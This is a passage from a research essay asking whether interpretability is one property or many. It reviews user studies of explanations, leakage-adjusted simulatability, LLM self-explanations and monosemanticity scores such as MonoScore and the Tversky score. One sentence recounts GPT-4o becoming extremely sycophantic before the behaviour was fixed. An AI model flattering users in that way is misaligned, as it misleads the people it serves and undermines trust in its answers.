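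A score like this is an index, similar to a ranking of cities by rent, crime and weather. The parts define the total, so they don't need to correlate, and removing one changes what the index measures. No experiment could show that the weights are correct, because the right weights depend only on what the user cares about. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) takes this approach to faithfulness, complexity and two measures of how stable an explanation is, and argues that the balance between them should suit the task.

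In the one-factor model, by contrast, the underlying quantity causes the scores, as a fever causes both a high thermometer reading and a hot forehead. Removing one score should therefore make the estimate less precise without changing what it estimates. A score that tracks the underlying quantity more closely should also count for more, so the weights are no longer a matter of taste.

Anyone can combine several scores into one, so an overall interpretability score is no evidence that interpretability is one property. The evidence has to come from how the separate scores relate to each other.

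### Conflict in principle and conflict in practice

Two properties conflict in principle if no explanation could score well on both, whatever method produced it, and in practice if current methods improve one while making the other worse.

Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that compactness and exact agreement conflict in principle. He measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the same outputs. Any explanation with a shorter program must disagree with the model on some input, because if it agreed everywhere, its program would compute the model's outputs while being shorter than the shortest program that does so.

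In the example above, suppose the 50 inputs that the rule gets wrong have no pattern. Adding a list of these exceptions would make the rule exact, for a total of 52 lines. There are $\binom{1000}{50}$ ways to choose 50 inputs from 1,000, so any exact explanation needs about $\log_2\binom{1000}{50} \approx 282$ bits to identify the exceptions.

However, the limit depends on the complexity of the function, not on the size of the network. A network with a million weights that only checks whether a number is even has a short, exact explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) concludes from the literature that no single explanation will have every desirable property, but Rao's theorem supports the narrower claim that this conflict is unavoidable only when the function has no short program. The theorem is also about outputs, and an explanation that had to reproduce the internal steps as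 well would need at least as much information, so the conflict would arise more often.

Even when two properties unavoidably conflict, a small loss in one may allow a large gain in the other. In the example, 50 of the 52 lines handle the last 5% of inputs. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) reports a similar pattern for explanations of a classifier's decisions on 50 images of handwritten digits. The explanations became smaller as the guarantee weakened, and they shrank fastest near certainty, so giving up a little certainty made them much simpler.

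In dictionaries, ease of reconstruction can conflict with recovery of the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 128 known features. Dictionaries that used 20 features per input recovered 98.4% of the known features, but those that used 50 recovered only 23.4%, even though using more features per input should make reconstruction easier.

Zhang and Wang found another example, which they call feature sharding. A dictionary learns several features for one concept, which write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In one dictionary for a small language model, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In the test data, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations usually made the model more likely to predict the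 same chosen word, by similar amounts.

A sharded dictionary can score well on the usual measures, with good reconstruction, a low L0 and few dead features, and still be redundant. Penalizing dead features during training may even encourage sharding. But a different training objective could penalize duplicates directly, so I consider this a conflict only in practice.

### The unifier's reply

Someone who thinks interpretability is one underlying quantity can accept all these trade-offs. On a timed arithmetic test, each person can go faster by making more mistakes, but people who are better at arithmetic are both faster and more accurate. In the same way, a shorter explanation of a given network may be less accurate, but a more interpretable network has explanations that are both shorter and more accurate.

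Rao's framework lets us state this precisely. For a network $f$, let $\varepsilon_f(k)$ be the smallest error that any explanation of complexity at most $k$ can achieve. This curve never rises as $k$ increases, so every network has a trade-off of some kind. If one network's curve is below another's at every $k$, the first network is more interpretable in the unifier's sense, at least in compactness and accuracy. If no two curves cross, all networks can be ranked in a single order despite these trade-offs.

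But the curves for two networks can cross. Network A, described above, has a two-line explanation that is 95% accurate and an exact explanation of 52 lines. Suppose network B has an exact explanation of 20 lines, but no two-line explanation that is right more than 60% of the time. B might compute something like a checksum, where knowing part of the procedure is little better than guessing. A is easier to explain in two lines, but B is easier to explain in 20, because its explanation is then exact, while A's rule and 18 of its exceptions give only 96.8% accuracy. Which network is more interpretable therefore depends on the chosen length or tolerance for error.

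The best response for someone who thinks interpretability is one quantity is to add the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections, as the compression argument does. B then counts as more interpretable, with a total of 20 lines to A's 52. This is better than an arbitrary index because both parts are in the same units. But it is the right total only for someone who needs every answer to be correct, since someone content with 95% has no reason to count A's 50 exceptions.

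The reply also depends on whether the claim is about networks or dictionaries. If it is about networks, a trade-off between two explanations of the same network is not evidence against it. Lipton's comparison of linear and deep models is better evidence, because it compares different models and their order changes. If the claim is about dictionaries, two dictionaries for the same model are separate cases, so trade-offs between them do count as evidence against it.

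In one case, Hu and colleagues gained stability but lost explained variance by allowing fewer active features. Someone who thinks interpretability is one quantity could reply that this only moved the dictionary along its own tradeoff between sparsity and explained variance, and that a fair test compares dictionaries with the same number of active features (L0). That seems reasonable, but it weakens their claim, because the scores would then reflect one quantity only after sparsity was fixed, and sparsity is itself one of the things the scores measure.

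## The case that interpretability depends on the reader and the task

The previous two views treat interpretability as a property of a network or of an explanation of it. A third view is that understanding always depends on who the reader is and what they are trying to do. The quote circuit has 12 nodes regardless of who reads it, but on this view that count is not evidence of interpretability until someone shows that smaller circuits help a particular kind of reader with a particular task.

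Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) gave an early version of this view in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms, and argue that people need it when they can't write down everything they want from a system. For example, the designers of a clinical system may optimize it for cholesterol control and leave out whether patients will keep taking the treatment. What gets left out differs from task to task, so the useful explanation probably does too. A doctor at a bedside has to grasp an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days. An expert may even prefer a larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more opaque one, although the smaller one would score better on compactness.

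### Three grades of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability into three grades by how close they come to real use.

| Grade | Who takes part | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Do doctors diagnose patients better with the explanation? |
| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Can people predict the model's output from the explanation? |
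| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Is the model sparser than its rivals? |

Functionally-grounded tests require the fewest resources. They use proxies such as L0, description length and the number of edges in a circuit. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, but they also allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

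Circuit size doesn't yet meet the main condition, because Gao and colleagues didn't compare how well people understand large and small circuits. They could reasonably claim the exception for immature methods. But even a successful validation would only cover the readers and tasks in the experiment, and experiments on simulatability suggest this is a serious limit.

### A clear model and its mistakes

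Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its output. They chose the apartments so that the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw the real prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

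People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it adds \$350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though seeing the bathroom coefficient should have made the mistake easier to spot. The same happened in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels.

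In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. This suggested that the coefficients had been distracting people from the odd layout. To check, the researchers warned some participants in the fourth experiment that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again did worse at correcting the model when they weren't warned, but there was no significant difference among those who were.

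The two-feature model was the same whether or not its coefficients were shown, so no score computed from the model alone could have predicted these results. Scoring the coefficients as an explanation would not have predicted the warning's effect either, because the warning removed the harm without changing the model or the coefficients. The harm depended on where the reader's attention was. However, these were lay people using a very simple model, and interpretability researchers studying a transformer may behave differently.

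### Which explanations help people predict a model

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The explanations were for two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned over \$50,000.

Of the five explanation methods, LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input and shows the weights. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction is very likely to stay the same. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits to the input that flips the prediction. Prototype is a network that classifies an input by its similarity to known cases and shows the closest one. Composite combines the other four.

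Hase and Bansal used two tests. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output on new inputs, then repeated both steps with explanations added to the examples. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted the model's output on an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. Half the inputs were ones the model got wrong, so students couldn't succeed by giving the right answer instead of the model's.

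The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
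| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance. The methods rank in almost the opposite order on text and tabular data, with a rank correlation of −0.9. That would be expected if the best explanation depended on the task, but the margins of error are 8 to 13 points, so much of the order may be noise.

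An accurate explanation can fail to help people predict what a model will do. In one film review, the model rated "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". When an edit replaced that word with "teary" and made other changes, the model's prediction switched to negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't help students predict the switch.

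People's ratings of an explanation don't seem to indicate how well it helps them predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction, and found no evidence that students predicted the model's output more accurately with explanations they rated higher. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

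### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can also make a model's answer easier to predict by revealing it, which is called label leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that had to choose what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. It chose "exhaustion" and explained that if you run too hard, you are likely to be exhausted. Anyone who reads this explanation can guess the model's choice but learns very little about how the model made it.

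Hase and colleagues' correction uses a simulator, a second language model that predicts the first model's answer. It makes three predictions: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it gets the answer right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The score is then

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

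where each $\Delta$ is the simulator's accuracy with both the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone, within that group.

Here is an example with invented counts for 100 explanations.

| Group | Cases | Right from input alone | Right with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 76 | +35 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 8 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 60 | 84 | +24 points |

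The overall gain is 24 points, but the adjusted score is only $(35 - 20)/2 = 7.5$ points. The adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so the large size of the leaking group doesn't obscure the fact that the other explanations are misleading. The correction is only partial because the leaking group's gain still has half the weight, and some or all of that gain may come from the leak.

The adjustment makes a large difference. On a set of common-sense questions, the simulator was right 92.3% of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1% with explanations people had written. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human ones 14.7. Crowd workers didn't make this distinction, and the best predictor of their ratings was whether an explanation gave away the answer.

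A language model standing in for a person is itself a proxy, so Hase and colleagues checked it by doing the simulator's job themselves on 600 cases. Their judgements of which explanations leaked had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the simulator's, but the correlation was only 0.29 for whether an explanation helped. Scores also varied with the choice of simulator. In another set of tests, human explanations scored 4.3 points with one language model and −1.1 with another, although retraining the first with a different random seed also changed the score by a few points.

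### Language models that explain themselves

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to language models' explanations of their own answers. Suppose a model says that dolphins can swim, and explains that all aquatic animals can. A reader will expect it to say that starfish can swim too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the original answer was correct.

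In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to longer outputs. They broke each of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate claims and had people check whether each claim held for the model's output on a related input. The proportion that held was 81–89% for news summaries but only 51–59% for medical suggestions. However, this measure doesn't subtract what most readers would have guessed anyway, such as that a news summary will mention the main event.

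Other researchers measure that baseline. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in which the reader predicts the model's answer to a new question before and after seeing the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the same approach with yes/no questions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average when the reader was a weaker language model and by about 15 when it was a stronger one, since the stronger model could already predict more of the answers without help.

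Hong and Roth also tested 28 people on GPT-4's explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They conclude that explanations help both people and language models, but an accuracy gain this small could be due to chance. The language-model reader was a poor substitute for the human readers. It agreed with their predictions about 60% of the time, and random guessing would produce 50%.

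Results from newer models are no clearer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models on five language-model readers of different strengths. The original models' explanations helped none of them. Explanations from trained versions helped the weak readers but made the strong readers perform worse, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Another group reported a positive result in 2026, and the difference may come from the choice of tasks.

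These explanations often help weaker language models, but there is little evidence that they help people much. Because models write these explanations about themselves, the results are weak evidence about how useful circuits or dictionary features would be.

### Judging by the task

If interpretability depends on the task, researchers could stop looking for a general score and measure performance on tasks that matter. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for this in late 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers would choose a measurable task related to safety, such as detecting deception, and test whether a method improves the results, rather than aim to understand networks completely. They could also test whether dictionary features help steer a model's behaviour.

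The argument for focusing on a task is that complete understanding may take too long, and a task provides regular feedback about whether research is on track. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes a case that supports the concern that interpretability research may not be useful. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and system prompt, without needing to find a circuit, as far as the public knows.

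Pragmatic evaluation resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation, except that it may not involve a reader. For example, a detector can catch more deception without anyone understanding the network better.

Researchers may therefore end up pursuing task scores instead of understanding. An analysis can reveal how a network works without beating a simple method on any current task. If task scores decide which projects continue, researchers will drop such analyses and keep methods that improve the score without explaining anything. For example, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words might help auditors find problems even if its descriptions include reasoning that the activations don't contain. Interpretability methods also take extra work because they use a network's internals, yet they are judged against methods that use only inputs and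 outputs.

Potts makes a broader case for understanding. He compares the view that AI needs results rather than theories to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. If he had to assess a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term, but also invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. He also wants methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, so he partly agrees with the pragmatists on the remedy.

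The choice of task matters a great deal. Gao and colleagues used their nesting circuit to predict that the network would fail on very long lists. Researchers could make this a scored task by asking participants to predict failures that ordinary testing hasn't found. Understanding the network would then improve the score, though a participant with a bad explanation could still score well by luck.

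### Whether this answers the one-or-many question

Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open whether a score could measure something general even if interpretability depends on the reader and the task. They suggest building a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and performance in each cell, then looking for a few hidden factors that explain the pattern.

We can also ask whether interpretability is one quantity or many using people's performance instead of the scores. If the one-factor model holds, each method has a single level of interpretability, and each task has a loading that measures how much that level helps people do the task. If the loadings are positive, the methods rank in the same order on every task, apart from noise. Different readers can also be separate rows.

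In at least two experiments, the same change improved one outcome and worsened another. Showing people the two-feature model's coefficients made them better at predicting its output and worse at correcting its mistake. Training the Qwen models made their explanations better for weak readers and worse for strong ones. A single factor with positive loadings can't produce either result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call interpretability a "latent property", but they expect design choices to affect its outcomes in different ways, which allows for more than one factor.

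Two reversals don't show that every cell in the table needs its own explanation. A few factors, such as the reader's expertise and the time available, might predict most of the results. If so, a score validated on some tasks could be useful for others. Testing this would take a lot of work, because each cell requires an experiment.

Faithfulness fits this view least well, because whether the network uses a quote detector doesn't depend on who is asking. An explanation can also satisfy its reader and still be wrong, as the large rise in confidence among Hong and Roth's participants suggests. So even if understanding is always relative to a reader, an explanation's usefulness to that reader can't replace checking it against the network.

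## How monosemanticity is scored, and where the scores part

Researchers can disagree about whether a single unit, the smallest thing they score for interpretability, is monosemantic. This is because "a single meaning" has several readings, and the common scores are based on different ones.

### Five readings of "a single meaning"

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use. They may call a unit monosemantic because it

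- fires on a coherent set of inputs,
- reliably detects a particular concept,
- has a short description in ordinary language,
- plays a single causal role in the model's computation, or
- cannot be split into smaller components.

The paper argues that some of these criteria give inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, others make a unit easier for people to understand, and only the last two define monosemanticity. Under this definition, a unit is monosemantic if it represents one variable that causally affects what the model computes, and if splitting it up wouldn't give a better explanation at the chosen level of detail, or grain.

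A dictionary feature could fire only on Arabic script in a model whose later layers don't use the feature's direction. The feature would meet the first three criteria, but "Arabic script" would be its meaning to an observer, not its meaning in the computation. Conversely, a unit could track a variable that the model relies on but people have no word for. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* notes that much work on sparse autoencoders assumes in practice that each feature is "human interpretable in isolation". On the two-criteria account, this is a further assumption, because a unit can have a single meaning that no person would recognize.

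A harder test is the toy neuron that Bricken and colleagues used to show polysemanticity without superposition. It fires on two unrelated features, A and B, so it is polysemantic by the first criterion. But whenever it fires, whether on A or B, the model splits its prediction between the two features' next tokens. "A or B" is therefore a single variable in this model's computation. Separating A from B would add a distinction that the model doesn't use, so the neuron seems to count as monosemantic.

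We could avoid this result by requiring the explanation to cover why the neuron fires as well as what it does. The neuron's incoming weights have to detect A and B separately, so splitting the neuron would improve that explanation. The two criteria don't specify which kind of explanation they require.

How finely features are divided also matters. Leask and colleagues (2025), whom Zhang and Wang cite, found evidence that dictionary features are not atomic, partly by breaking them down with a second sparse autoencoder. A feature for polar bears might split into "bear" and "white animal". This split helps explain how the model tells polar bears from brown bears, but not why it mentions the Arctic.

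So the two criteria describe a single meaning *to the network* better than the other three, but they are also the hardest to score, because they require experiments on what each unit does and a decision about how finely to distinguish meanings. Most scores in use measure coherence, detection or description instead, so on this account they are at best evidence of monosemanticity.

### Scores that need known features or labels

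One simple approach is to ask how much of a unit's response goes to its favourite thing. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, the true features are known because the researchers made them. They switch on one feature at a time and record $h_{ij}$, the activation of neuron $i$ when only feature $j$ is on. The score is the neuron's strongest response as a share of all its positive responses:

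$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(0, h_{ij})}$$

The paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a neuron never fires. A neuron that responds to exactly one feature scores 1, and the paper's cutoff for calling a neuron monosemantic is 0.999. The result is less sensitive to the exact cutoff than it might seem, because in one model with 1,024 neurons, a group of them scored almost exactly 1.

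Below the cutoff, the ratio is harder to interpret. A neuron that responds equally to two features gets 0.5, and so does one that responds at strength 1 to one feature and at 0.01 to each of a hundred others. The first neuron has two meanings, but the second arguably has one, plus the slight interference that superposition produces.

Class selectivity applies the same idea to labelled data, by comparing a unit's average response to the class that activates it most with its response to the other classes. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines an even simpler score, purity, as the fraction of a unit's activating images that belong to the most common class among them. The 81% for the Arabic-script feature is the same kind of fraction, counted over tokens instead of images.

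Both scores treat one class as one meaning. If the labels name types of object, a unit that fires on anything red will have low purity, even though "red" is a single meaning. A unit with 100% purity can still be a poor detector of its class, for example if it fires on three polar bears but fails to fire on a thousand others. Hu and colleagues' score avoids fixed classes by having a judge find the largest group of inputs that share a concept, but the result then depends on what the judge counts as one concept.

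Two recent scores also use labels, but in ways that reveal more about detection. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Feature Monosemanticity Score for language models and concluded that existing sparse autoencoders isolate features incompletely. The score is based on how a concept classifier's performance changes when researchers remove or add features, as explained in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026). If the classifier fails without one feature and improves little when others are added, that feature carries the concept more or less alone.

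This tests whether one feature captures a whole concept, which is slightly different from testing whether a feature responds to only one concept. Suppose a dictionary divides French text between two features, one for prose and one for dialogue. Each has a clear meaning, but a classifier for French needs both. Conversely, a feature could fire on all French text and also on chess notation, and nobody would notice if the labelled data contained no chess.

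Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare the whole distribution of a unit's activations from one concept to another. According to Filus and Pokuciński, their score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, this is

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M)$$

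where $KL(P\,\|\,M)$ is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode samples from $P$ with a code designed for $M$. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they never overlap.

Unlike purity, distributions capture how strongly a unit fires. But a unit can separate two concepts without having a single meaning. A unit that fires at strength 1 on every cat and 0 on every car gives a divergence of 1 bit. If it instead fires at 0.5 on every car, it responds to both cats and cars, but the divergence is still 1 bit because we can still tell from its activation which of the two is present.

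### MonoScore

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) proposed a score, now usually called MonoScore, that measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. It needs no class labels.

It takes three steps. A separate, pretrained image encoder first turns every image into a vector, and the similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Next, the unit's activations are rescaled so that its lowest activation in the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Finally, each pair of images gets a weight equal to the product of its two rescaled activations $\tilde a_n$ and $\tilde a_m$, and the score is the weighted average similarity:

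$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

For example, four images might have rescaled activations of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. The first two images are very similar, and the third is unlike either.

| Pair of images | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
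| Any pair with 4 | 0 | any | 0 |
| Total | 1.4 | | 0.94 |

The score is $0.94/1.4 = 0.67$. If the unit stops firing on the third image, only the first pair has any weight, and the score rises to 0.9.

The unit's score rose when it stopped firing on the third image. This is what we want if that image was a plate of food and the other two were photographs of polar bears. But if it was a cartoon of a polar bear that the image encoder placed far from the photographs, the unit now misses a correct case and is a worse detector. MonoScore rises by the same amount either way. A unit could score close to the maximum by firing on just two near-identical photographs. If it fired on only one, no pair would have any weight, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues give such units a score of 0.

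Results from real dictionaries fit this pattern. Pach and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer active features per image had higher scores overall but much worse reconstruction. Explained variance fell from 74.9% with 50 active features to 31.3% with one.

The preprint by Pach and colleagues gives the formula for the score with the number of pairs in the denominator instead of the total weight. In the example, this would give 0.157 before the change and 0.15 after it, so firing on less would lower the score. But they describe the score as a weighted average, and they report units that score 1.00. To score that high under the printed formula, a unit would have to fire at close to full strength on nearly every image in the dataset, and all those images would have to look alike. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues give the formula with the total weight in the denominator, and both groups probably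 computed that version.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also made the score much faster to compute. Comparing every pair of 65,536 images took them about 25 minutes. Their faster method took 1.2 seconds, which is fast enough to use the score in training. It goes through the images once and keeps three running totals for each unit: $u$, the sum of its activations; $v$, the sum of their squares; and $w$, the sum of the image vectors weighted by activation. The top and bottom of the fraction are then $\frac{1}{2}(\|w\|^2 - v)$ and $\frac{1}{2}(u^2 - v)$. In the example, $u = 2.2$ and $v = 2.04$, so the bottom is $\frac{1}{2}(4.84 - 2.04) = 1.4$, as before.

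### Does MonoScore match human judgement?

Pach and colleagues compared MonoScore with the judgments of 71 people. For each question, participants saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 questions with three responses each, the majority chose the unit with the higher MonoScore 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, barely better than guessing, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

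This is decent evidence that MonoScore captures the coherence of a unit's strongest inputs. It provides little evidence about the other four readings, and it doesn't test the part of the score that comes from weakly activating images, because nobody saw those images.

The same paper reports that in every layer tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature in a dictionary of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86. Some of this gap may come from the rescaling step. An original neuron can have negative activations, and rescaling maps its most negative activation to 0 and an activation of zero to a value in the middle. The neuron then counts as half active on images it hardly responds to, and its score moves towards the average similarity of all images.

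The quote type classifier would have this problem if one scored it on text in the same way. Its values would become roughly 1 inside double-quoted strings, 0 inside single-quoted strings and 0.5 elsewhere. If each kind of string accounts for a tenth of the tokens, pairs of double-quoted tokens get only about 4% of the total weight. The score would mostly reflect text outside strings, even though this unit comes close to having a single meaning.

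MonoScore also depends on the image encoder. A unit that fires at random will, on average, score the mean similarity of all pairs of images. Filus and Pokuciński measured this baseline as 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP, and their MonoScores followed the same order, with CLIP giving the highest. A score of 0.5 is therefore well above chance with DINOv3 but no better than chance with CLIP. Pach and colleagues mostly used DINOv2, and their original neurons' scores of 0.01 suggest that its baseline is also low.

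Finally, a dictionary's best unit can improve while its typical unit gets worse. In Pach and colleagues' experiments, the best score reached 1.00 in dictionaries 64 times as wide as the layer. But scores across the whole dictionary improved only up to four times the layer's width, then fell below those of the narrowest dictionary. A wider dictionary has more units and so more chances of a high top score, which makes a best score of 1.00 much weaker evidence of a good dictionary than it sounds.

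### Strong activations and weak ones

Researchers often judge a unit by the inputs that activate it most. This is convenient, but including weaker activations can change the judgment. Suppose a unit fires at strength 1 on 10 images of polar bears and at 0.2 on 40 unrelated images, each from a different class. Each pair of bear images has a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1.

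| Score | How it treats the 50 images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity of the top ten | Ignores the other 40 | 0.90 |
| MonoScore | Weights pairs by strength | 0.33 |
| Purity | Counts every image equally | 0.20 |

The unit looks excellent by the first score and poor by the last. All the scores are calculated correctly, but they differ because the weaker activations are more numerous and each score weights them differently.

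Whether the weak activations should count depends on what the network does with them. The unrelated images account for $40 \times 0.2 = 8$ of the unit's 18 units of total activation, or 44%. If later layers respond in proportion to activation, describing the unit as a polar-bear detector leaves out almost half of what it does. If later layers filter out weak signals, the responses to the 40 images are harmless noise. None of the three scores distinguishes these cases, because they depend only on when the unit fires. Distinguishing them requires ablating the weak activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes, which means returning to the causal reading.

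Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a real unit of this kind. Its strongest activations all relate to polar bears or ice, but its weaker ones include sports and food. It still ranked 426th by MonoScore in its dictionary.

Selecting only the examples that activate a unit most strongly also affects descriptions of the unit. Zhang and Wang summarize work by Paulo and colleagues (2024), who had a language model describe features from sample texts. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples were too narrow to predict the weaker ones, and descriptions based on uniformly sampled examples were too broad. Descriptions scored better when the examples were drawn evenly from every level of activation.

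### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński designed the Tversky Monosemanticity Score to depend on neither labels nor an outside image encoder. It compares images by the dictionary features they activate. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled the similarity of two objects using the features they share and the features that distinguish them.

A feature counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average in the training data. Let $B_n$ be the set of features active on image $n$. In the version they tested, the similarity of two images is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either:

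$$S(B_n, B_m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

The score of a unit is the average of this over up to 1,000 random pairs of the images that activate it.

For example, if one image of a polar bear activates "bear", "snow" and "fur" and another activates "bear", "snow" and "water", they share two of the four features, for a similarity of 0.5. The reasoning is that a unit with one meaning should fire in similar surroundings. Filus and Pokuciński give the example of bird wings, which tend to appear with beaks and feathers.

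However, some concepts have no typical context. A red car might activate "red", "metal" and "road", and a red apple "red", "fruit" and "leaf". The two images share one feature out of five, so a unit for "red" scores 0.2 on this pair. The score therefore partly measures how specific a concept is, or how predictable its context is. Filus and Pokuciński recommend it especially for natural images, where concepts often occur together in sensible combinations.

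Sparsity also affects the score. Any two images that activate the same unit share at least that feature, so if each activates $m$ features, their similarity is at least $1/(2m-1)$, which is about 0.05 for $m = 10$ and 0.008 for $m = 64$. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores in one type of dictionary when it used 10 features per image than when it used more. They attribute this to sparser features being more concentrated, but some of the difference could come from this higher minimum. The average score in one of their dictionaries was only 0.084, so a few hundredths would matter.

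Its rank correlation with MonoScore across individual units was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 dictionaries with DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 with CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński attribute the lower agreement to CLIP's high baseline similarity, which distorts MonoScore. This seems plausible, but a high baseline alone wouldn't explain why the CLIP correlations were much lower in the sparsest dictionaries than in the others.

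In one case where the scores disagreed, a unit's top images showed animals, textures, boats and food. Its MonoScore was around 0.3 and its Tversky score was 0.05. MonoScore ranked it above a unit that fired on islands and musical instruments, while the Tversky score ranked it below. It is hard to say which order is right because both units look polysemantic.

### From correlation to effect

These scores describe when a unit fires, but both groups also did experiments that bear on what units do. Pach and colleagues attached a dictionary to the vision part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They gave the model a blank white image, asked for a short love poem, and strengthened a feature that fires on pencils. The more they strengthened it, the more attributes of pencils the poem mentioned, until it was only about pencils.

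They then repeated this with 1,000 features and asked the model for a one-word description of the image. The answer's average similarity to the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Images have a similarity of 0.185 to random class names and 0.283 to the correct ones. So a feature's effect on the output often matches the images that activate it. This is evidence about dictionary features but not about MonoScore, because they took the first 1,000 features and didn't report whether those with higher scores had cleaner effects.

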